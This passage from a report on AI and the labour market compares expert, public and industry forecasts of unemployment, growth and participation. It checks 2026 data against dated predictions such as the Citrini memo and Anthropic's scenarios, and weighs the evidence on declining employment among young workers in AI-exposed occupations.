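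Some people in every group were far more pessimistic than the median. A quarter of the superforecasters, only eight or nine people, saw at least a one-in-ten chance that under rapid AI progress, labor force participation would be 15% or lower in 2050. At 15%, about six in seven American adults would neither have a job nor look for one. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, but forecasting tournaments measure accuracy over months or a few years, not decades.

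If AI progresses rapidly, a quarter of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of unemployment reaching 20.9% or more in 2050. The equivalent figure for economists in 2030 was 9.9%, which is about the peak reached after 2008 and the bottom of the 10% to 20% range that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of. Without assuming rapid progress, a typical economist gave only a 10% chance to unemployment above 7.8% in 2030. By comparison, James van Geelen's estimate looks high. He gives a 10% to 15% chance to something like the scenario in the Citrini memo, in which unemployment passes 10%.

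### What the experts disagree about

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and found that they disagreed mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. They were testing the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that most disagreement about AI and growth came down to how soon people expected powerful AI.

To get this result, they used each economist's forecasts for the expected future and for rapid progress, and their probability of rapid progress, to calculate what that economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. This let them divide the total spread of the forecasts into four parts.

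| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the effects of a given level of AI | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about those effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The method could have produced Cunningham's answer. In the paper's hypothetical example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to raise growth from 2% to 8%. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects it to raise growth from 2.4% to 6%. Disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11% of the spread, and disagreement about its effects for only 3%. The real economists answered differently because few thought even rapid progress would change growth that much.

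The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about AI's effects. This probably matters little for growth, since the economists' median 2030 forecasts for slow and moderate progress differed by only 0.6 points. The researchers worry more that the "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent may have pictured AI that only just met the description and another something far beyond it.

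The result is also less useful for judging rare disasters, because it describes the whole spread of forecasts and a collapse would be at the very edge. Suppose participation can fall below 45% only if AI progress is rapid, and has a 14% chance of doing so in that case. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 7% or less, which implies an overall risk of about 1% or less. Another quarter gave it 20% or more, which implies about 3% or more. So disagreement about AI progress can triple the estimated risk of a collapse while hardly affecting the spread as a whole.

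### A second survey, a few months later

All respondents had answered by the end of February 2026, so the forecasts don't reflect any AI system released since. Between 9 February and 2 March, researchers put a shorter version of the questions to a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which included 54 economists, 126 AI experts and 51 computer scientists. Their answers give some evidence of how the forecasts might have changed.

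The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% median in the main survey. (The 14% quoted earlier is an average, pulled up by a few high answers.) Yet both groups expected growth of 2.5% in 2030 and, if progress was rapid, participation of 55% in 2050. The groups contained different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it fits the finding that economists' forecasts depend more on their view of the economy than on their view of AI. News of a better model probably wouldn't persuade many of them that a collapse was coming, but evidence of layoffs might.

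The panel's computer scientists were much more pessimistic about work. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress was 50%, and a quarter of them expected 30% or less. But they expected the economy to be growing by 5.5% a year by then, so their forecast is closer to the slow route, in which the economy booms but leaves most people out, than to a slump.

### A depression could hide between the dates

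The survey asked about 2030 and 2050, so its forecasts would not show a depression that began and ended between those years. Similarly, a correct forecast in 1929 that unemployment would be about 5% in 1950 would not have shown that it would reach 25% in 1933.

None of the main questions covered a stock market crash, a banking crisis or a cyberattack either. AI policy experts often mentioned an investment bubble in their written explanations, more than any other group. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary lists war and social collapse among economists' reasons for thinking rapid progress could end badly. These fears were hard to express in answers to questions about average growth. One economist described AI "potentially destroying most of human civilization and thus reducing GDP growth to 0", although output would presumably fall by more than half in that case, rather than stop growing.

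Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents stayed too close to the past, because the survey displayed a chart of historical data next to the questions. Staying close to the past helps when forecasting a normal year but hurts if AI breaks the historical pattern, and whether it will is in dispute.

Prediction markets don't measure the likelihood of an economic collapse caused by AI. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people can bet on whether the United States will have a recession, and the price of a bet works as a rough probability. Polymarket's contract for 2025 would have paid out after two quarters of falling output, whatever the cause. The price of such a contract reflects risks from tariffs, oil and interest rates as well as AI, and the contract pays the same for a mild recession as for a depression.

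A further problem with a market on a true collapse is that the price could stay too low even if many traders were worried. Anyone betting on a depression in the 2030s would have to lock up money for years, and might reasonably doubt that the exchange would still exist to pay them.

### What the public expects

Opinion polls seem to show much more alarm. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and only 5% expected more. Among AI experts, 39% expected fewer.

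But expecting fewer jobs is very different from expecting a collapse. People who think AI will eliminate one million American jobs and people who think it will eliminate 100 million would both choose "fewer". So could the median economist in Karger's survey, who expected participation to fall and the economy to grow. Pew's question doesn't cover how many jobs would be lost, how fast, or whether the people who lost them would be poor.

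When asked for numerical forecasts, members of the public were less pessimistic than the economists. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 60%, or 58% with rapid AI progress, compared with the economists' 58.3% and 55%. They also expected slightly lower unemployment in 2030 than the economists did. Having to choose a number while looking at a chart of past data may have made them more cautious than they would be in a poll.

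A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 came closer to measuring fear of a collapse, with 71% of Americans saying they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Their concern doesn't show that they think this is likely, since people can reasonably worry about something they think has a 5% chance of happening.

The public also wanted stronger protection than the economists. In Karger's survey, 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee for any adult who wanted one, compared with 14% of economists, who much preferred retraining. Yet the economists predicted that, if AI progress was rapid, guaranteed jobs would raise participation by two points in 2030, twice as much as retraining. Their forecast of participation that year is 2.2 points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, so guaranteed jobs would make up nearly all of the difference.

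## When do optimists and pessimists expect the worst effects?

Most pessimists who give dates expect the worst effects on jobs between 2027 and 2036. Most optimists give no date, which makes their predictions harder to prove wrong. The first five claims in this table are warnings and the rest are reassurances.

| Who | When | What they expect | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize | 2025 | Wages below subsistence | 2045 | One-in-three chance |
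| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs gone, unemployment of 10% to 20% | 2026 to 2030 | "Could" happen |
| Staff of Senator Bernie Sanders | October 2025 | AI replaces nearly 100 million American jobs | 2035 | "Could" happen |
| James van Geelen, founder of Citrini Research | February 2026 | Unemployment of 10.2% and a market crash | June 2028 | 10% to 15% chance |
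| Daron Acemoglu, economist at MIT | October 2026 | American unemployment triples | 2036 | Worst case, if nobody acts |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton | April 2025 | Gradual change, with more people supervising AI | Several decades | Adoption stays slow |
| Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic | July 2026 | No noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 | None given |
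| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | June 2026 | People stay at the centre of the economy | No date | None given |
| Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which hires experts to train AI | October 2026 | People do less dull work and produce more | No date | Demand for their expertise grows |
| Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, venture capitalists | By April 2026 | AI creates more work than it removes | No date | None given |
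| David Autor, economist at MIT | Undated interview | AI could help rebuild the middle class | No date | Depends on how people use it |

Tawil (2026) cites the figure from Sanders' staff in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He counts Andreessen, Tan and Autor among those "excited" about AI and work. Andreessen and Tan, both investors, expect large-scale job creation by default, while Autor considers it only possible. Autor called the fear of general unemployment misplaced, according to Amanpour & Co.'s *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class, Says MIT Economist*.

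Estimates for the same year can differ widely. Sanders' staff wrote that nearly 100 million jobs could be lost by 2035. The McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, thinks AI could force 11 million American workers into new careers by then, as NDTV's *Unemployment May Triple In US* reports. McKinsey's outcome is also much milder because those workers would still have careers.

### Amodei's warning

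Amodei told Axios on 28 May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years (Duffy, 2025, *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass*). Unemployment averaged 18.2% in the 1930s, so a lasting rate of 20% would be on the scale of the Depression.

Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would probably not be enough by itself to raise unemployment to the 20% he mentions. Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff hold about 62% of American jobs. If a fifth of those jobs are entry-level, which is a guess, losing half of the entry-level ones would raise unemployment by about six points, to roughly 10%, assuming nobody who lost one found other work. To reach 20%, AI would also have to displace many experienced workers, or the layoffs would have to cause a slump that cost other people their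 jobs.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since then. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and feared a lasting underclass. In May he sounded more hopeful, saying that if AI automated 90% of a job, the other 10% would expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. This would protect jobs only if customers wanted far more of what these people produce. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". That month, Anthropic (2026) similarly wrote in its economic policy framework that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor".

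None of these changes altered the dates, but it is no longer clear when the five years start. They end in May 2030 if counted from the Axios interview, and in January 2031 if counted from the January essay, from which Tawil quotes the phrase "in the next 1–5 years".

### Acemoglu's worst case

Acemoglu used to be known for expecting little from AI. In a 2024 paper he found that it would affect less than 5% of jobs and have only a "modest" effect on GDP over ten years (Shibu, *AI Isn't 'Revolutionary Change,' and Its Benefits Are 'Exaggerated,' Says MIT Economist*). In April 2026 he disputed Amodei's forecast and said technologists often fall prey to "motivated reasoning", Kashmir Reader reports. In June he still put AI's total contribution to productivity over the next decade at roughly 0.55% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

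Then in October he told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that American unemployment could triple within a decade. That would put the rate at about 12%, somewhat higher than in 2009 and half the peak of the Depression. He called this the worst case if nothing is done. According to NDTV Profit, he also said he didn't know what AI would be capable of in 15 years.

The warning can be consistent with his low estimate of productivity, because a technology can displace many people while saving their employers very little. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout machines and one person to watch them. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies". Korinek and colleagues work out a case of this kind for 2030, in which AI spreads at a middling pace and creates no new tasks for people, and investment responds slowly. GDP is 7.2% higher than it would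 have been without AI, but workers' total income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

Acemoglu's statements about speed are harder to reconcile. *AI and the future of the job market* (Daniel, 2026) quotes him as saying in February that much of AI was "still in the lab" and had not spread to the productive sector. In October he said that a change that took 80 years in the Industrial Revolution was now taking one or two. An economy changing that fast should gain far more than 0.55% in a decade, unless nearly all the automation were so-so.

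### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, McCrory and colleagues published three scenarios for Anthropic's research institute in September 2026. The scenarios differ in how much work AI does by January 2030 and how hard it is for displaced workers to find other work. "Knowledge workers" here means the 62% of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
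|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI helps with or does | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 that AI automates | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

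Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a version for general readers, compares the modest scenario to the arrival of the internet. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7% reached in the best year of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, the economy would double every four and a half years if it kept growing at its 2030 rate.

Growth and unemployment can both be high because machines produce the additional output. In the extreme scenario, an insurer sells more policies but needs fewer people to process them, whereas in a normal recession it lays people off because it sells fewer policies.

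The people it lays off then struggle to find work for three reasons. Pay in knowledge work falls too slowly for employers to keep everyone on, closing about half the gap in a year. Few programmers can quickly become electricians or nurses, so Korinek and colleagues assume that a knowledge worker's search for other kinds of work is only 4% as effective as a search within their own, compared with 17% in normal times. Growing industries also take months to advertise all their new jobs. By 2030, knowledge jobs employ about 13 fewer of every 100 people in the labour force. Roughly five of those 13 have moved to other work and eight are still looking.

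The 17.9% unemployment rate among knowledge workers depends heavily on how slowly their pay falls. If pay adjusted at once, only 2.6% of them would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay hardly changed, 24% would be unemployed. So AI could still have left knowledge workers worse off in 2030 even if unemployment were low.

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, told Truthdig that this mixture of growth and joblessness was impossible because the unemployed would stop buying things. Korinek and colleagues did leave out the effect of layoffs on spending, so their model can't produce a displacement spiral with any inputs. But workers as a group earn as much in the extreme scenario as they would without AI, since higher pay in other jobs makes up for the losses in knowledge work. Demand would not fall if the owners of capital spent or invested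 their gains.

The amount of investment is harder to believe. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56% more capital by 2030 than it would have had without AI. Using the report's ratio of capital to output, that is about $66 trillion of additional machines, buildings and computers in three and a half years. Even if GDP had been a third higher throughout that period, the additional output would total only about $38 trillion. For comparison, the OECD expects the American AI sector to invest nearly $2 trillion in 2028.

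Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed more investment than past saving rates would allow. Their reason is that companies can build computing capacity quickly and raise money for it worldwide. Falling computer prices would also lower the cost. Even so, if the extreme scenario happens at all, it will probably be in a different decade from the one projected.

Storm reached a similar conclusion by looking at productivity. He calculated that it would have to rise by 42% in five years, which he called unprecedented. China came close to such rates while catching up with richer countries, but no country that already had the best technology has done so.

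Economists who read an early draft also disagreed. Some thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The typical answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of 4.6% in 2030. About one in ten respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

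### Does Anthropic's head of economics contradict its chief executive?

In July 2026 McCrory wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment had been 4.2% in June, and there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people. He also found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among workers in less exposed jobs. He didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

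He says this is because AI's abilities are uneven. Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any job in the government's catalogue of occupations, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes. People with more expertise also get better results from it.

Amodei's five-year forecast can't be refuted after fourteen months, so Lichtenberg's headline goes too far in saying that this explains why Amodei was wrong. McCrory's own forecast ends in July 2027, and in the scenarios he helped to write, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change comes after 2027. Unemployment could stay near 4% until July 2027 and still reach 10% by May 2030, given that it rose by five points in about two years after 2007.

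McCrory's evidence rules out the earliest date in Amodei's range, since a year passed without anything like the losses he described. It's weaker evidence about entry-level jobs in general, because the official figures classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate whom no law firm will hire therefore doesn't count as an unemployed lawyer.

Amodei and McCrory disagree mainly about what AI is. Amodei describes a "general labor substitute" that competes with people at everything, while McCrory describes a tool that works best in the hands of an expert. If McCrory's description is still accurate in 2030, most of the losses Amodei warned of won't have happened. But it could stop being accurate within a few model releases, and his unemployment data can't show when that will happen.

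### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for slow change. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades and stayed under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products. Researchers can publish a better method every month, but making a reliable product from it takes longer, and organisations then have to change how they work.

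Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Narayanan and Kapoor expect offices to need a similar redesign before they gain much from AI.

They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to demand more evidence before they trust the next product.

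Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much work it does. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use at work took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. Korinek and colleagues make the same distinction with newer data. About 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by size, yet they assume that AI does only a tenth of the work it could do.

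Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people to spend their time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. New work would then appear about as fast as old work disappeared.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It pointed out that many doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adopt them. AI companies also face few barriers to using AI in their own research, so progress could speed up even if hospitals adopt AI slowly.

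Both sides later co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until AGI arrived, and that AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Their main disagreement about dates is therefore over whether AGI is close.

The slow case has held up better on adoption than on AI's limits. Tawil reports that on 220 professional tasks, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83% of the time. In July, McCrory still found no effect on unemployment. But electricity may be a misleading guide to how long the delay will last. A firm can rent an AI model right away without rebuilding anything, and the model can write much of the software that connects it to the firm's records.

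### Bad years first, or good years first?

People who expect equally large changes can disagree about their order. Some expect a painful transition and then abundance. In CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, Clara Shih, who used to run AI divisions at Salesforce and Meta, doesn't rule out an AI utopia but expects "a lot of hurt" on the way. The order is the same in the model that Korinek and colleagues use. Displaced workers suffer most around 2030, but in the long run, once they have found other jobs and firms have built enough machines, wages usually end up higher than they would have been without AI.

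Others expect good years before the worst effects. In Korinek and Suh's work, wages can rise steeply while people are still needed for the last few tasks, then collapse once machines can do those too. Barnett, who worries about land and energy, places the danger even later. A boom in pay around 2030 would therefore not reassure anyone who holds this view.

Van Geelen's memo places the crash first, within two or three years. Truthdig does too, but for the opposite reason, as it expects AI to disappoint investors.

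Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect any particular year to be the worst. But if they are right that adoption will be slow, the people who financed the data centres could lose money. AI companies need about $3 trillion of revenue by 2030, and they won't get it from customers who take twenty years to reorganise their offices. Slow change would therefore give workers time to adjust but could still cause an investment bust.

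If unemployment were still near 4% in early 2028, it would count heavily against van Geelen and somewhat against Amodei. It would be compatible with slow change and with a boom before a decline.

### What moves the dates

Tawil traces the disagreement about jobs to how fast AI improves and is adopted, and how fast new work appears. Adoption makes a large difference in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do 14% of the tasks in the economy and was doing a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. In the extreme scenario, it can do 50% of tasks and does 60% of those, or 30% of all tasks. If AI became that capable but firms adopted it only as fast as in the modest scenario, it would do 10% of all tasks, less than in the substantial scenario.

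AI's share of tasks would have to double about every nine and a half months to get from 1.4% to 30% by January 2030. Doubling every year would bring it to 30% at the end of 2030, and doubling every two years would bring it there in 2035. Real adoption wouldn't be so smooth, but Amodei's dates and Acemoglu's could both fit the same process at different speeds. The slower version would do less harm, because more people would retire or retrain along the way.

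The assumption about new work is the hardest of these to assess. Tawil cites research finding that 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. That is good evidence that new work appears, but 78 years is too long to help a clerk who loses her job in 2028. Korinek and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo finding that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then replaced about half of what was lost over the next thirty years. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new work, which didn't happen in any of these periods.

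Politics could bring the dates forward or push them back. Tawil notes that the American government is trying to speed up adoption, partly to stay ahead of China. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) points out that the scenarios leave out opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development, both of which could cause delays. Acemoglu's forecast is worded to depend on policy, so unemployment of 4% in 2036 would not necessarily prove him wrong, since he could attribute it to governments heeding the warning.

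### Who gains from a forecast?

Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion two months after it published its scenarios, according to Truthdig. Its filing implied that it could sell to a market worth $40 trillion a year, a figure derived largely from the earnings of knowledge workers worldwide. A company with that plan also promotes its product when it warns that AI will soon replace office workers. Amodei told CNN that it was "definitely not in my economic interest" to suggest taxing AI companies. He is right about the tax, but the prediction itself could attract investors.

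An AI company can also gain by sounding reassuring. Tawil listed Altman among the alarmed in April 2026. By June, Altman was saying that his industry had underestimated how far it could keep people "at the center of everything". Shih doubts that the laboratories have changed their minds, and thinks they want to win over a worried public. Andreessen and Tan invest in technology companies, and Foody's company earns money by finding people to train AI, so all three would lose if voters turned against AI.

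The academics have less money at stake, but they do have reputations to protect. Acemoglu has spent years arguing that automation can hurt workers, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*. McCrory's position is the most awkward, because his finding that Claude isn't putting people out of work may please regulators but gives investors a reason to doubt that $40 trillion.

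## Has any of it begun to happen?

Very little of it had begun to happen by the end of November 2026. American unemployment was 4.0%, and new claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to their lowest level in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times. The two worrying exceptions are that workers' share of business output has dropped to its lowest level since records began in 1947, and that people in their early twenties have lost ground in occupations where AI can do most of the work.

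### The Citrini memo's dates for 2026

James van Geelen's memo gives dated figures for 2026, so anyone can compare them with what has happened, though he didn't offer the memo as a forecast.

| In the memo | What happened | Did it come true? |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 near 8,000 in October | Technology shares fell about 20% between June and early December | A weak test either way |
| AI layoffs begin in early 2026 | Layoffs in October were the lowest in over two years | No |
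| Job openings below 5.5 million in October, down 15% in a year | 7.7 million, up 8% | No |
| About 1.7 unemployed people per opening | About 0.9 | No |
| Ten-year Treasury yield starts to fall from 4.3% | Long-term interest rates rose | Almost certainly not |
| Job postings fall sharply in software, finance and consulting | Finance openings rose, and layoffs rose in the sector that includes software | Mostly not |
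| Fast growth in output | 4.3% annual pace from July to September | Yes |

Job openings are the most useful of these measures because van Geelen and his critics made different predictions about them. In his story, employers have lost interest in hiring office staff by the autumn. The Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026) reports that actual openings in October were the highest since May 2024. EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026) reports that they rose by 569,000 over the year.

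The memo's ratio of unemployed people to openings was even further off, at nearly twice the real figure. With 5.5 million openings and 1.7 unemployed people for each, about 9.4 million people would have been unemployed, roughly 5.5% of the labour force. The actual unemployment rate in October was 4.1%.

Employers advertised more jobs in October than in September but hired 100,000 fewer people, 5.37 million in all. The economist Carl Weinberg wrote that this could mean weaker demand for workers or a shortage of suitable ones, and that nobody knew which.

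The memo's claim about office postings was least accurate in finance. Financial firms accounted for three-quarters of October's rise in openings, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). Professional and business services, which include consulting, had the biggest fall in layoffs of any sector. The information sector fits the memo better. It laid off 2.7% of its workers in October, the highest monthly rate on record outside the start of the pandemic. The sector includes software publishers, but also film studios, newspapers and telephone companies, so AI may not explain all of the layoffs.

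The ten-year Treasury yield is the interest rate at which the American government borrows for ten years. In the memo, it falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over the four months after October, because investors see that consumers will soon spend less and therefore expect lower interest rates. The real bond market was moving the other way. *AI, work and the next downturn* (2026), a website from AI, Work and the Economy that follows 29 economic indicators, puts the thirty-year yield at about 5.71% on 7 October, its highest in 24 years. The two yields usually move together, and a ten-year yield of 4.3% would have been unusually far below the thirty-year one. In early December, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates within days.

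This is weaker evidence against the spiral than the job openings are. War in the Middle East has pushed up oil prices, which adds to inflation and so raises yields. That rise could hide a modest AI-driven fall in demand.

The share-price marker is a poor test of the memo's scenario, whether the index was above or below 8,000. In the memo, a boom comes before the crash, but people who expect an AI investment bust also expect a boom first, and optimists expect a boom with no crash. Fast growth is a poor test for the same reason, and also because its cause was partly different. In the memo, output grows because AI agents do the work of laid-off staff, while the Los Angeles Times attributes the growth of mid-2026 partly to investment in AI.

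So the labour market hasn't followed the memo's schedule, and the memo's correct predictions aren't evidence for the mechanism it proposed. Van Geelen put the chance of something like his scenario at 10% to 15%, so he presumably expected this outcome too. The spiral could still start later, when AI is better and more firms use it.

### A record low for workers' share of output

The labour share is the only figure that has moved almost as the memo described. Labour's share of American business output was 93.4 in AI, Work and the Economy's October figures, on an index where 2017 is 100, down 3.3 points, or 3.4%, in a year. In the memo, the labour share falls from 56% to 46% in four years, an average of 4.8% a year, so the real fall was about 70% as fast as the fictional one. At the real rate, a 56% share would fall to about 49% in four years.

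One year is a short time over which to judge the labour share. Profits rise sooner than pay in a boom, so the share often dips when output growth speeds up. Oil producers have also been earning more because of the war. AI could be lowering the share without replacing any workers, because chipmakers and other suppliers to data centres make very large profits with relatively few staff.

The next step in van Geelen's loop is a fall in spending, and that hasn't happened. The Straits Times attributes the small number of layoffs mainly to strong consumer spending and investment in AI. So far, this looks more like the beginning of an Engels' pause than a displacement spiral.

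Average hourly earnings, however, rose only 3.0% in the year to November, according to RTTNews, the weakest growth in nearly six years. With fuel and living costs high, many workers' pay may buy less than it did a year ago. In the memo, real pay also falls in 2026, but AI is the cause.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that people have already lost jobs to AI comes from a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied anonymous records from ADP, a payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment by age.

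Between late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 6%, while employment of older people in the same occupations grew by 6% to 9%. Employment of young software developers fell further, to nearly a fifth below its peak.

The main result comes from comparing changes in young workers' employment within the same firm, between occupations more and less exposed to AI. If a bank cuts its young staff by 10% in every occupation because business is poor, the method finds no effect. If it instead cuts young programmers by 15% and young security guards by 2%, the method finds a gap of 13 percentage points. Across the firms in the data, young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the less exposed ones. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate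 tasks, and was small or absent where they use it to help them learn or check their work.

In their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Roughly 12 million Americans of that age have jobs. If a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, which is a guess, a 19% shortfall is about 560,000 jobs, which is a large loss for those young workers but only 0.3% of American employment. Unemployment could therefore be 4.0% even if this Stanford study were entirely right and AI were the only cause.

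Remote work is a rival explanation. The jobs that AI can do overlap with those that people can do from home, because both are mostly done at a computer. Beginners may be worth less to an employer when nobody sits nearby to teach them. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at one large company in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023). Before the pandemic, engineers who worked in the same building as their whole team got 22% more written feedback on their code than those with distant teammates. Most of that advantage disappeared once everyone worked from home. An employer who noticed this might stop hiring juniors for reasons unrelated to AI.

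Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed this objection by leaving out occupations suited to remote work, and their result held. That supports their case, though it leaves a fairly small group of highly exposed jobs, such as receptionists. The timing also fits AI better than remote work. Offices emptied in 2020, but the gap opened after 2022 and was still there in 2026, years after many firms had called people back. Remote work could explain part of the gap, but it is hard to see why its effect would have come so late.

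Higher interest rates are the other serious possible explanation for the fall in jobs for young workers. Technology firms hired too many people in 2021, when borrowing was nearly free, and advertisements for software jobs started to fall in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Comparing workers within a firm rules out this explanation only if higher rates hurt all of the firm's young staff equally. They may not, because training a junior programmer is an investment that takes years to pay off.

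*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by the Harvard researchers Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, reached a similar result to the Stanford study using a different design. It followed about 285,000 American firms. From early 2023, junior employment fell at firms that had adopted AI, relative to firms that hadn't, while senior employment kept growing. The decline came mostly from adopters hiring fewer juniors, rather than dismissing more of them. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. But remote work and interest rates could explain the pattern only if they affected adopters more than other firms.

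### What calm totals can hide

In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Xupeng Chen expects hiring freezes to be the first sign of displacement and the hardest to see. A layoff leaves a record because the worker claims benefits and the employer reports it, but there is no record of a job that a firm never advertises. Displacement could therefore be well under way before the usual statistics show it, which Chen calls an "observation gap".

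About 3.3 million Americans quit their jobs each month. If employers stopped replacing one in ten of them, the country would lose 330,000 jobs a month without any layoffs. Benefit claims would stay low, and newspapers would report a calm labour market.

But under a freeze on that scale, payroll employment would fall by nearly four million in a year. Instead, employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October 2026. November's loss of 6,000 and the downward revisions to earlier months lower that average but don't change the conclusion much. So any freeze must be small, or hiring elsewhere must be making up for it.

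There is some sign of the second. Health care and social assistance accounted for 107% of net job growth in the two years to August 2026, according to *AI, Work and the Economy*, which means the rest of the economy lost jobs overall. Most of those losses date from 2025. This year hiring has spread to other sectors, and health care accounts for a little over a third of the new jobs, *Hindustan Times* reports. Factories have added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000, partly because of data centres.

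The website's measure of office employment was flat over its latest period, though an economy growing this fast would normally add office jobs. ADP (2026) found that net hiring was negative for the year in professional and business services, the sector where layoffs declined most in October. This pattern is consistent with a hiring freeze, but one sector is weak evidence that AI caused it.

People can also drop out of the unemployment figures by leaving the workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports a labour force participation rate of 61.6% for August, down half a point since January, or about 1.4 million people. AI is an unlikely cause of most of the decline. The bureau counted 441,000 "discouraged workers", who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. Even if all of them had given up since January, they would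 explain less than a third of the fall.

The bureau's wider count, of everyone outside the labour force who wants a job, was 5.7 million. Adding them to the unemployed would raise August's unemployment rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, but the gap between the two rates is not a sign of recent change, because the 5.7 million had hardly changed.

Retirement explains much of the decline in participation, but it can't explain a fall among people aged 25 to 54. Their participation rate had stayed between 83% and 84% since 2023, then dropped by 0.6 points in June 2026. That drop deserves more attention than the headline rate, although one month's survey results can be misleading.

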